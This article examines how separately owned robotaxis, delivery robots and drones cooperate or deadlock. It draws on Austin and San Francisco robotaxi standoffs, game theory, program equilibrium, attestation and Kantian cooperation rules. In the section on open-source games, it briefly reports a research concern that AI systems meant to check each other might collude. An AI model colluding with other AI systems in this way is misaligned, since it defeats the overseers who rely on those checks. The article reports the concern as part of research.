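# Pro-social behaviour and cooperation between independently owned robots, automated vehicles and drones

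## When machines of different owners meet in public space

Robotaxis, delivery robots and drones steer themselves through shared streets, pavements and airspace. Each works for its owner, usually a company. When there were few such machines, they nearly always encountered people driving, cycling or walking. Now several companies run them in the same cities, so they also encounter each other. Two machines that meet may have different owners and different software, and no way to exchange messages. A machine behaves pro-socially when it puts itself at some disadvantage so that another party is better off. Engineers and researchers who work on this draw on robotics, traffic engineering and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

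Waymo, a sister company of Google, added 771 vehicles to its Texas fleet in about six months, and the number of autonomous vehicles Tesla had registered there rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

### The standoff in Austin

In October 2026 three robotaxis (self-driving taxis) from different companies blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, and passers-by filmed them. The vehicles were a Waymo, a box-shaped Zoox made by an Amazon subsidiary, and a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The radio station 610 KONA's page *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates the event to 25 October, a Formula 1 weekend with heavy taxi traffic, though its headline wrongly calls all three vehicles Cybercabs. Mario Herger (2026),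 in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post from the following day, called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis.

The fullest description is in *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?"), from the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Cars were parked along both sides of the street. The Cybercab and the Waymo were heading the same way, with the Cybercab stuck behind a parked car and the Waymo in the middle of the road. The Zoox came from the other direction and reversed a little at a time until a parked vehicle behind it left no more room. Meanwhile, the Waymo kept advancing on it, although there was already space to drive past. The footage ends before the street clears, so it does not show how the three vehicles got out.

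Other accounts agree that the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on and that the Waymo kept moving forward, but they disagree about who backed up. In *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, the Cybercab reversed to make room and went back and forth several times without breaking the deadlock. That item is a user's upload and relies on what the person filming reportedly said. According to 610 KONA, the Cybercab stood still while the Waymo drove round it. World Journal's version gives the most detail about positions and movements, which is only a modest reason to favour it.

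Explanations for why the Waymo kept advancing are conjecture. World Journal reported that some viewers guessed its software had mistaken the front of the Zoox for the back, and so was following a car that it registered as driving away. People on Instagram saw an aggressive attempt to make the Zoox reverse. The video is compatible with both explanations. If the first is right, the software misread the scene, and more consideration for other vehicles would not have helped. If the second is closer, the software read the scene correctly, and the problem was how it decided which vehicle should give way.

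More generally, Herger points out that developers trained these vehicles around human drivers, and that the vehicles now encounter other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. 凤凰网 blames the lack of any communication channel between brands, which leaves each car to decide from its own sensors where two human drivers would use a glance or a wave. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox add radar and lasers. Two vehicles in the same street may therefore not detect the same gap.

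Austin had another standoff about a week later. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Simon Alvarez (2026) passed on the account and photographs of a passenger in the Cybercab. A Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as a second Waymo pulled up behind the Cybercab. The cause looks clearer here, since by the passenger's account one car was on the wrong side of the road.

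### One owner, and two kinds of machine

Two cases with a single owner count against blaming all this on rivalry between companies. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two Waymos sitting motionless at a junction near Fifth Street and Alton Road, both apparently waiting to turn, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right and the bystanders cheer. The date of the video and the reason for the wait are unknown.

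The other case took longer to clear. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos jammed a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*. Waymo acknowledged that two of them had bumped lightly while making multi-point turns. A third, coming the other way, stopped. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the jam ended after a worker in a safety vest opened the driver's door of one car, which then backed up on its own and let another drive uphill.

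In both places one company owned every vehicle in the jam, so it had nothing to gain by getting one of its cars through ahead of another. The cars presumably ran much the same software, and this similarity may even make a standoff more likely. A program that keeps a car waiting until the other car moves will work with a human driver, who eventually loses patience, but two cars running it will both keep waiting. Waymo has not said that this happened in Miami Beach, but the possibility shows that a standoff can result from badly matched actions even when there are no conflicting interests, and which of the two caused it is not clear from video alone.

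Unlike all of these, a collision in West Hollywood involved two different kinds of machine. A Waymo hit a small, wheeled sidewalk robot from the food-delivery company Serve Robotics. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* dates the collision to 27 December 2024. A crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, almost certainly concerns the same event, though the public version withholds the exact day and street names. According to that report, the Waymo was starting a right turn on a green light at a recorded 4 mph (about 6 km/h) while a delivery robot was crossing against a steady red hand. Nobody was hurt. *Robot versus robot*, an item by the television station FOX 10 Phoenix, leaves out the red signal. It describes the robot as crossing "just fine" when the Waymo ran into it, and eventually freeing itself and carrying on.

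The red hand is plausible, since Waymo had an interest in recording the signal and a short news clip may well have missed it, but Waymo is the only source for it. Whether or not the signal showed a red hand, neither machine stopped in time. A signal can determine which machine goes first only if both obey it or one allows for the other's failure to do so.

### In what sense a machine is self-interested

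A robotaxi is self-interested in the sense that somebody built it to pursue the goals of its owner or operator, which doesn't require assuming that it has wishes. In his commentary *Designed to Cooperate* (2021), Seng Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, describes separately owned machines that share roads and walkways while each follows its own agenda or its owner's. He notes that earlier research on cooperating robots mostly dealt with groups under a single owner or controller.

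Each machine serves its owner's goals first. A robotaxi company sells rides, a delivery company sells on-time meal delivery, and a city with a cleaning robot wants clean pavements. A robotaxi that lets three others go first at a narrow gap does not help its own passenger.

Operators lose money when their machines fail to meet those goals. A vehicle stopped in the road earns no fares, and if it cannot free itself, the company sends someone out, as Waymo did in San Francisco. These costs also give operators reasons to treat other companies' machines well, because a crash with a rival's car is expensive whoever caused it, and videos of a blocked street are bad publicity.

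Pro-social aims affect a machine's behaviour through the objective its software is designed or trained to meet. Driving software typically compares several possible movements and picks the one with the best score, based on factors the developers choose, such as collision risk, traffic law, passenger comfort and progress along the route. Where software learns by trial and error, the developers set a reward that serves the same purpose. The software will normally treat another company's vehicle as a moving object to avoid. Unless the developers add a term for the time that vehicle loses, the delay does not affect the score. Developers may leave this term out without meaning any harm.

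An operator's interests, its software's objective and its machine's behaviour may not match. An operator might profit from a reputation for courteous driving while its software is scored only on journey time, and then the machine will drive less courteously than its owner would like. Conversely, developers who tune a car to be extremely cautious may produce one that gives way to everybody, a disadvantage the company never chose to accept. A machine's behaviour in the street is therefore weak evidence of what its owner intended.

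### Avoiding harm, coordinating, cooperating, helping

People use "cooperative" loosely for any road behaviour that goes smoothly. The word covers four different things, and the incidents help to distinguish them.

Avoiding harm is the least demanding. In October 2026 Tesla released clips of its robotaxis stopping for other companies' vehicles, which Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes. In one of them a Waymo takes a right turn too wide and enters the Tesla's lane, and the Tesla halts until it has gone. In a night-time clip the Tesla brakes for a car of Avride, another robotaxi company, that is merging too close from the right. Both manoeuvres benefited the other vehicle. But a collision would have cost Tesla far more than a few seconds, so braking was also the best thing for Tesla. (Tesla chose the clips, for a site promoting its safety record, so they are no guide to how often its cars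 behave like this.)

Coordination means fitting actions together, such as settling who goes first, and it need not involve generosity. The two Waymos in Miami Beach had to turn one at a time, and either order would probably have suited their owner.

Parties cooperate when they act so that together they do better than if each had ignored the other's interests. Two delivery robots from rival firms that agree to use opposite sides of a pavement are cooperating, and both may benefit. Loke mostly uses the word in its everyday sense of working together towards a shared aim. That sense is slightly narrower, because two robots on one pavement may share no aim beyond getting past each other.

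*Engineering Pro-Sociality With Autonomous Agents* (Paiva, Santos and Santos, 2018) gives the standard definition of pro-social behaviour: people or artificial agents "perform costly actions that benefit others". Its examples include voluntary help, gifts to charity, and sharing information or resources. The paper is mainly about how machines might make people more pro-social, but the definition applies unchanged to two machines.

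An action should count as "costly" only if it leaves the machine's owner worse off than the best available alternative would have. Tesla's braking fails that test, because every alternative was worse for Tesla. The Zoox in Austin is a harder case. If it did reverse, as World Journal reports, whether that was costly depends on what the Waymo would have done otherwise. If the Waymo was never going to move aside, backing up was the quickest way out for the Zoox too, and it gave up nothing. If the Waymo would have pulled over after another second or two, the Zoox gave up its own passenger's time, or its own next fare, for somebody else. Reversing would be self-interested in the first case and pro-social in the second, and nobody can tell from a video which it was.

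### What the acts would be

Loke argues that builders should make cooperation the first thing a machine tries, and gives the most concrete list of what pro-social machines might do for each other. In his examples, a delivery robot and a cleaning robot make way for one another. Robots from different manufacturers form a single file where a walkway narrows, even though this lengthens their trips. Machines warn each other of hazards, help each other find parking, and share the sensor data they collect on the way. When one breaks down or ends up somewhere dangerous, others help it.

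Loke mentions a burden for only some of these acts. Looking at what each act requires is mostly enough to work out who bears the burden and who benefits.

| Act | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Making way | The owner of the machine that stops or pulls aside, in seconds | The owner of the machine that passes, and anyone held up behind it |
| Moving in single file | Every owner whose robot drops back, in longer trips | Pedestrians, who keep the rest of the width; the robots too, if they would otherwise have jammed |
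| Warning of a hazard | The sender, very little, since its sensors have already found the hazard | Machines that come along later, whoever owns them |
| Sharing sensor data | The contributor, in transmission costs and in knowledge handed to competitors | Everyone who can read the resulting map |
| Sharing parking information | The sender, little, unless it needs the space itself | The vehicle that finds a space sooner, and the traffic that it no longer holds up |
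| Aiding a broken-down robot | The helper's owner, in a late delivery and some risk of damage | The owner of the stranded robot, and people whose path it blocks |

The costs in the middle of the table are small but differ in kind. A warning about a hole in the pavement gives away almost nothing, while sensor data may be something a company could sell or use itself. Loke's examples of such data include maps of mobile bandwidth, crowds, temperature and where a city's cherry trees are in bloom. A fleet that keeps a good traffic map to itself has an advantage over one that shares it.

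Self-interested owners have the clearest reason to cooperate over parking. Loke cites earlier work suggesting that vehicles which help each other find spaces could each benefit, because a vehicle that sends information about spaces will later need to find one itself. Owners have the least reason to help a stranded robot, since the burden on the helper's owner is immediate and that owner may never need help in return. A helper's build also limits what it could do. Loke leaves the form of aid open, to depend on the fault and the other robots' capabilities. For most delivery robots, helping would probably mean reporting the breakdown or keeping clear of it, more than pulling another machine out of a gutter.

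When robots coordinate to travel in single file, pedestrians benefit too, although they have no part in the arrangement. But two fleets that cooperate perfectly to keep their robots moving along a crowded pavement may be a nuisance to pedestrians.

### Three games from the street

Whether an owner has reason to build such behaviour into a machine depends on what the other owners do. Game theorists describe this situation with payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each party. In traffic, a payoff is often the number of seconds saved or lost. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them. Below, saying that a machine "prefers" an outcome means only that its owner's payoff is higher there.

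The Stag Hunt is named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag is worth more to both of them, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Two robotaxi companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to fit a radio that would let their cars agree on who goes first at a narrow bridge. If both fit it, both save time. If only one does, it has paid for equipment that the other company's cars can't respond to. There are two equilibria, one where both fit the radio and a worse one where neither does. The companies hold back because each doubts that the other will go ahead, not because either is tempted to cheat. A credible promise might be enough to remove that doubt.

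In Chicken, each party prefers that the other give way, and both do worst if neither does. Two vehicles meeting between rows of parked cars, like the Waymo and the Zoox, are an example, provided that both had registered the scene correctly. Reversing takes a few seconds, while standing bumper to bumper delays both vehicles longer. There are again two equilibria, but each favours a different vehicle, so here the owners disagree about which is better. A convention can settle this with a shared rule such as "the vehicle going uphill has priority". Once both vehicles follow the rule, neither gains by being the only one to break it. The rule can be worth having even if it is unfair on a particular occasion. Both vehicles may also give way and sit waiting, which would look to a bystander much like the incident in Miami Beach.

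Of the three games, the Prisoner's Dilemma makes cooperation hardest. Each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Two delivery companies, for example, might be able to upload blocked pavements to a free public map. Uploading costs each of them a little and mostly helps the competitor. If the competitor uploads, a company can read the map and save itself the expense. If the competitor does not, uploading helps a firm that gives nothing back. The only equilibrium is that neither uploads, and both fleets keep running into barriers that the other had already found. A promise to upload helps much less here than a promise to cooperate does in the Stag Hunt, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

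The game two machines are in depends as much on the arrangements around them as on the act itself. If the operator of the map admits only companies that contribute, a company that withholds its data no longer gets free information. A company that contributes alone still spends resources on a map with no one else's data, while two contributors both benefit. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Loke believes that many of the situations on his list resemble the Stag Hunt. For shared data, that depends on who is allowed to read the map. For the robot stranded in the gutter, it depends on whether its owner's machines could ever return the help.

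## How this differs from cooperation between people and between programs

Human drivers also face the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they usually resolve them with a glance, a wave or the horn. Programs on the internet cooperate by following procedures that engineers agreed on in advance. Separately owned machines on a street can use some of both methods, but they lack much of what makes each one work.

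### Compared with people

Drivers who meet at a narrow gap can make eye contact to confirm that they have noticed each other, and one can raise a hand to settle who waits. Robotaxis of different brands have no equivalent of these gestures, which makes cooperation harder, especially in the game of Chicken, where one small signal would often be enough to settle who gives way. A robotaxi can slow early to show that it is giving way, but this helps only if the other company's developers trained their software to recognise the signal.

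Shame stops some drivers from pushing in, and a driver who has just been let out of a side street may be more willing to let out the next one. A machine feels neither shame nor gratitude, so cooperation is harder when its developers left courtesy out of its objective. But a machine also doesn't get tired or angry, so it will apply a give-way rule the same way after ten hours behind slow delivery vans as it did in the first minute. This consistency makes cooperation easier because other companies can plan around it.

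People also punish each other in small ways. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two people repeatedly divided blocks worth money. One player took the best blocks several rounds in a row. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether to retaliate, then did so in the next round, which neither of them won. After that they took turns. A robotaxi does not retaliate unless somebody programs it to, and a car that blocks a rival's car to punish its owner also blocks the bus behind. Without this kind of punishment, cooperation is harder to maintain, but feuds are less likely.

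Machines keep much better records than people do. A robotaxi can log which company's car gave way to it, where, and for how many seconds, while a human driver soon forgets. These records make it easier for fleets that meet often to repay favours. But each log belongs to one company, and the other may have no way to check it, as with Waymo's account of the red hand in West Hollywood.

The biggest difference is probably that a company runs much the same software in every vehicle it owns. When its engineers change how long a car waits before edging forward, the whole fleet's behaviour can change overnight. Nobody can retrain a city's drivers like that. Shared software makes cooperation easier, because a few engineers could agree on how to settle a recurring conflict between two companies' vehicles. But mistakes spread just as fast: one flawed update could make every car that Tesla has registered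 in Texas less cooperative, and other companies that had tuned their cars to Tesla's earlier behaviour would have to adjust them again. Vehicles running identical software can also deadlock with each other, as may have happened in Miami Beach.

Whiting and colleagues sort the barriers to cooperation between people and machines into two groups. The first consists of people's attitudes. Earlier studies found people more willing to lie to or cheat a machine than a person, and less willing to cooperate with a machine in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two machines do not have this problem, unless a developer creates a similar one by tuning a car to cut in ahead of a brand with a reputation for caution. The second group is strategic, and it remains when both parties are machines, because there may still be several equilibria and each party has to choose while the other is still adapting.

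In each round of the block game, two players alternately pick blocks until both have three. A set that matches in colour or shape, or has nothing in common, earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and any other set loses money. Both players earn most over time if they take turns having the most valuable set, but whoever lets the other go first has to rely on getting a turn later. A safer arrangement is fair in every round but pays less. None of the ten human pairs who had to play in silence took turns, and people in silent pairs earned $0.67 a round, against $1.08 for those who could talk. Pairs of machines often took turns without exchanging messages, but bullying was also more common between machines than between people.

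Both machines in each pair ran the same learning algorithm, so the result is closest to two cars from one fleet and may not mean that machines in general need to communicate less than people do. When the algorithm controlled a silent robot that played against people, the two sides cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot announced its plans or gave other social signals. In a further test, a person picked up the blocks for the algorithm, and the ten participants had similar trouble cooperating even though they did not know a machine was involved. Whiting and colleagues conclude that mismatched strategies mattered more than prejudice against robots, which is plausible, though the groups were small. Two robotaxis designed by different teams may well have mismatched strategies too, in which case a lack of communication would harm their cooperation more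 than it did between copies of the same algorithm.

### Compared with programs on a network

Loke points out that billions of networked devices already cooperate through well-defined protocols, while cooperation between autonomous machines in physical space has only begun to receive attention. When a shop's program books a delivery slot on a courier company's server, for example, both programs use an agreed format, a certificate confirms whose server it is, the shop's program can resend a lost request, and the shop can usually cancel the booking. A courier's robot that meets a cleaning robot on the pavement has few of these advantages.

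| Feature | Two programs on a network | Two machines in a street | Effect on cooperation in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A protocol lays down each step | Traffic law covers the usual cases, but often not who should back out of a gap | Harder |
| Identity | A certificate confirms who runs the other program | A camera shows a body and perhaps a logo | Harder |
| Information | Data arrive intact or fail a check | Sensors miss objects and misjudge speeds | Harder |
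| A failed attempt | The program tries again | The machines have moved closer in the meantime | Harder, until both have stopped |
| A mistake | The operator can often cancel or restore | Someone may be injured | Harder to take a chance on a stranger, though both owners want to avoid a crash |
| Other people | Usually not on the spot | Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers share the space | Harder, since an arrangement that suits both machines may endanger somebody else |
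| Conduct | Much of it stays hidden on the other server | Each machine can observe where the other goes | Easier |

A moving vehicle's inertia limits how long it can wait before deciding whether to stop. A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braking steadily at 4 m/s² needs about 2.1 seconds (8.33 ÷ 4) and 8.7 metres (8.33² ÷ 8) to stop. If the car is 20 metres from a narrow gap, it can travel another 11.3 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds, before it must start to brake.

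Two such cars heading towards each other have less time. Together they need 17.4 metres to stop, so if they are 30 metres apart, they cover the remaining 12.6 metres in about three quarters of a second. Any negotiation meant to spare both cars from braking has to finish within that time, minus the time the software and brakes take to respond. At 60 km/h each car would need four times the distance to stop, nearly 35 metres. A delivery robot at 5 km/h that could brake equally hard would stop within about 25 centimetres, so deadlines matter much less on the pavement.

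A car that has received no answer by its deadline has to brake as if the other car had refused. If both cars brake, they stop safely and no longer face a deadline, so they could exchange messages for as long as they liked, as two programs on a network can. The robotaxis on the narrow street in Austin were already crawling or standing still, so they had plenty of time to negotiate, but they had no common way to do it.

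### Programs that read each other's code

Programs, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player in a game submits a program, and a shared computer runs them all. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest cooperative program compares the other player's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

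The Prisoner's Dilemma over the map of blocked pavements illustrates this. Suppose the two delivery companies get a payoff of 3 each if both upload and 1 each if neither does. If only one uploads, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. When both submit the comparing program, the texts match, so both upload and get 3. If one company switches to a program that never uploads, the texts no longer match, so the other company's program also withholds and the company that switched gets 1 instead of 5. No other replacement can get it more than 1, because any change to the text makes the other program withhold. The companies can therefore cooperate without expecting to meet again or caring about their reputations.

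*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the comparing program back to work from 1984 and 1988. Tennenholtz's paper also proves a much more general result, which is roughly that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. Those outcomes include lopsided bargains. Two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so access to code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

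Comparing program texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that changing a comment is enough to end the cooperation, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Waymo and Zoox vehicles would never have identical software, and even two Waymos might not match when only half the fleet had been updated.

Later designs respond to what the other program does, so the exact text of its code no longer matters. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs written quite differently, but never with one that defects against them. Mathematicians have shown that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first.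 In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) instead describes a program that cooperates unconditionally in a small share of cases and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The occasional unconditional move stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Even partial knowledge of the other program may help programs cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more informative estimates allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. A logo on a car door gives similar information, since it narrows the possibilities to one company's software, though not to a particular version. Duclaux and colleagues worry about such cooperation, because AI systems meant to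 check each other might collude. Taxi companies could also abuse it by having their cars favour each other over a third company's.

Real driving software may be much harder to read this way. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had also scrambled all the other names. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models may do better, but the programs were small and the models had complete access to the code. A modern robotaxi relies on large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights that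 nobody can read like a program.

A robot's camera shows another robot's body and movement, but not its code. If the other robot sent its code by radio, the receiver still couldn't be sure that this was the code controlling it. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because the shared computer runs the same files that it compares. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their code secret. And a vehicle whose program chooses to leave another vehicle room can still fail to do so if its sensors mismeasure the gap.

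### Signed proof of which program is running

Remote attestation, in which one device proves to another what software it has, could close part of this gap. *RFC 9334*, a framework by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, divides the task among three roles. The attester is the device that must provide proof. A protected part of it measures the installed software, typically by computing a digest (a short code that changes when the software changes), and signs the result. A verifier compares this evidence with reference values for approved software. The relying party, here the other vehicle, receives the verdict and decides how to act on it.

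This would let companies keep their code secret. A testing body could examine Zoox's software in private, and a Waymo would need only the verdict that the car ahead runs a version that backs up when it is the car closer to a passing place. Birkholz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the Zoox could obtain the verdict beforehand and carry it like a passport, so neither car would have to contact the testing body in the middle of the road. The comparing program's rule would become "cooperate if the other program is on the approved list", which two different programs can satisfy. If a comment in the code were altered, cooperation could continue once the list was updated.

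A program that matches the list exactly may still fail to cooperate. *GrandDetAuto* (2019) distinguishes static attestation, which shows that the installed program is unaltered, from run-time attestation, which checks the paths the program takes as it runs. Only run-time attestation can detect an attacker making an unaltered program misbehave. Neither method shows that the approved program will cooperate in a situation that the testing body never tried.

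Sensors are another weak point. According to *SECREDAS* (2023), which deals with the security of connected vehicles, a bag of ice close to a sensor might make a car send slippery-road warnings in midsummer. This could happen even if all the car's software were genuine and the signature on the warning were valid.

The check also takes time. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a junction for a green light. They simulated the vehicle and the junction but used a real microcontroller for the vehicle's radio unit and a real roadside computer with a security chip. The junction grants the request only if the evidence is valid, recent enough, and processed before the vehicle arrives. In 50 trials on an otherwise quiet network, the decision took 423 milliseconds on average and no more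 than about 559 in 95% of trials. A car at 30 km/h travels 4.7 metres in 559 milliseconds, which is most of the three quarters of a second that the two oncoming cars had.

The age of the evidence made more difference than the decision time. The roadside computer renewed its evidence every two seconds, and Nikou and colleagues chose to reject evidence older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. Under that policy, the shortest workable distance from the junction is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the sum of the decision time and the age of the evidence at the time of the request. At 30 km/h, that is less than 5 metres with new evidence and about 21 metres with evidence two seconds old. A car that must still be able to stop if the request is refused needs another 8.7 metres, or about 30 metres in total.

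For ordinary courtesy between cars, a looser age limit would probably do, since a fleet is unlikely to have changed its give-way rules in the past few seconds. The half-second decision would then be the main constraint. The experiment attested the roadside computer and not the vehicle. For the vehicle's unit, it checked only a hardware address, which can be faked, and a digest, which tampered firmware could copy. Attestation between two cars would require secure hardware in both, and the measured times might not apply.

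### Where the contrast weakens

Like robots on the street, and unlike the courier's booking system, some software agents deal with strangers and take actions that can't be undone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give the examples of a finance agent with access to somebody's bank account and a procurement agent that negotiates supply contracts. Either may deal with a stranger, and a certificate that confirms the stranger's identity does not prove that the stranger is honest. Money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

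Caution is more disruptive on the street than between programs. A procurement agent that cannot assess a supplier can often wait an hour while someone checks, with little harm done. A moving car has a second or so to decide, and if it stops to be safe, it may hold up everyone behind it. The difference is one of degree, because an auction also closes at a fixed time, and a parked delivery robot can wait all afternoon.

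Connected vehicles have much of what programs on a network have. They use standard message formats, and *SECREDAS* describes how each vehicle signs its messages with a private key and attaches a certificate from a trusted body. But *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2018) lists reasons why a receiver may still be unable to rely on a message's contents: inaccurate sensors, modified parts inside the sending vehicle, and jamming or colliding transmissions that delay the message until it is out of date. Some nearby vehicles will also have no radio. If a Zoox sends a signed message that it has pulled over, the signature can confirm the sender, but the Waymo behind it still has to use its own sensors to check that the road is clear.

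## The rule to cooperate first

When a delivery robot meets another company's robot and no traffic rule covers the situation, its software still has to choose an action. In 2021, Loke proposed that in all such meetings a machine in shared space should attempt cooperation first and consider alternatives only if problems arise. The proposal appeared in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*.

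Loke models the idea on privacy by design and security by design, in which engineers treat privacy and security as requirements from the start of a project. Walkways, kerbs and parking spaces are scarce, and machines that try to outmanoeuvre each other waste them. Regulation can help, but he doesn't think it is enough by itself. A city might run a platform from which robots download the local cooperation rules, and might admit only machines certified as cooperative. He also argues that a machine that uses public space without cooperating behaves antisocially and unethically.

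### A maxim and a question

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or plan of action, that they could also want as a universal law. Loke uses this idea in two ways. First, "cooperate" is itself a maxim that every machine could adopt, so that what to do is decided in advance. Second, a machine can compare its options by asking, "What action would I want all of us to take?"

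The maxim and the question can lead to different choices when acting alone is better for both parties. Suppose two delivery robots would each get a payoff of 1 by travelling in convoy and 2 by taking separate routes. They would travel in convoy if they followed the maxim, but separate if they used the question. This conflict arises only if "cooperate" means working together, as it mostly does for Loke. If it means acting so that the parties are jointly better off, travelling in convoy would not count as cooperation. Loke's default rule is to "cooperate when you can and where appropriate", which would allow the robots to separate, but a programmer would still need a way to decide what is appropriate, which the question provides.

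Loke takes the question from the economist John Roemer. In most game theory, a party looks for its best action given what the others are doing, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, which is what "equilibrium" has meant so far. Roemer (2018) contrasts this with a "Kantian player", who looks for the single strategy that it would most like everyone to play. As Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, defines it, an action s\* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every party i and every alternative s,

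V_i(s\*, …, s\*) ≥ V_i(s, …, s),

where V_i is party i's payoff. Both sides of the inequality describe outcomes in which everyone acts alike, so a Kantian party never considers cheating while the others cooperate. It also looks only at its own payoff. Roemer insists that this is self-interest and not altruism, which makes the question easier to build into a machine that works for an owner.

Roemer offers the theory as an account of how people cooperate, but there is little evidence for this. In one experiment Roemer discusses, 34 pairs played a game in which one person could send money to the other, who received more than was sent and could return as much as they liked. Eleven people sent all their money, as the Kantian question recommends, but only three of their partners returned the amount it recommends. Developers can use the question even if few people reason this way.

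Loke's other source is *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), in which the philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways for a machine to apply Kant's test. In the simplest, the program checks a maxim for consistency and deduces an action from the facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion, and the third resembles revising a set of beliefs. The consistency check may achieve very little, since it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, as *Deontological Machine Ethics* points out. For example, a fleet's maxim might be to keep its map of blocked pavements to itself. Every fleet could do the same without contradiction, so the maxim passes the consistency check, but the Kantian question rules it out whenever all the fleets would do better by sharing.

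The idea that everyone acts alike is usually unrealistic for rivals, but it is nearly accurate for two Waymos with the same software. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) compares Roemer's idea with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", which rests on the prediction that if reasoning leads to an answer, everyone who reasons well will reach it independently. Roemer's Kantian party makes no prediction and ignores the possibility that the others will act differently. A Waymo can therefore rely on Hofstadter's prediction when it meets another Waymo, but the prediction could be wrong when it meets a Zoox, which runs different software.

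### How likely the other must be to cooperate

The two robotaxi companies deciding whether to fit a compatible radio were in a Stag Hunt. Suppose each company gets 3 if both fit the radio, a company without it gets 2 whatever the other does, and a company that fits it alone gets 0. The first number in each cell below is the row company's payoff.

| | Other company fits the radio | Other company does not |
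|---|---|---|
| **Fits the radio** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Does not** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

By the Kantian question, a company should fit the radio, because it gets 3 if both companies fit one and 2 if neither does. To predict whether it will gain, the company has to estimate the probability p that the other company fits one too. Fitting the radio brings 3p on average and doing without brings 2, so the company gains only if p is above 2/3. At even odds, fitting the radio brings 1.5 on average, which is less than doing without.

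If the payoffs apply to each meeting between two cars, p is the share of meetings in which the other car has the radio. Cooperating first is then much less risky for a company that already dominates a city, because many of the robotaxis its cars meet are its own. A company whose own cars make up 70% of the robotaxis they meet would average 2.1 from fitting the radio even if no rival followed. A company whose cars make up 20% would pass the threshold only if more than 58% of its rivals' cars had the radio.

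Roemer has claimed that in games of pure coordination, where the parties mainly need to match each other's choices, Kantian parties would drive selfish ones to extinction as the more successful type spread. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, modelled how the types spread and found that this does not always happen. The payoffs above may explain why, since companies that always cooperate earn less than companies that always act alone until cooperators make up two thirds of the population. Loke acknowledges the danger and adds that the other party may fail to cooperate because of a fault as well as malice. If a broken radio stops the other party from cooperating, the first company gets 0, as it would against a hostile competitor.

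### Sharing with a partner that does not

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish party has no reason to cooperate, even if it is certain that the other will. Suppose that sharing data lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3.

| | Other company shares | Other company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A company that asks the Kantian question should share, since each company gets 2 if both share and 0 if neither does. This holds even if the companies can choose to share only some of the time. If both share with probability p, each expects 3p − p = 2p, which is highest when p is 1. Roemer shows that the answer can fall short of full cooperation in other versions of the game. If the gain from cheating a cooperator is extremely large, each party would prefer that everyone cheat occasionally, so that each sometimes gets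 that gain.

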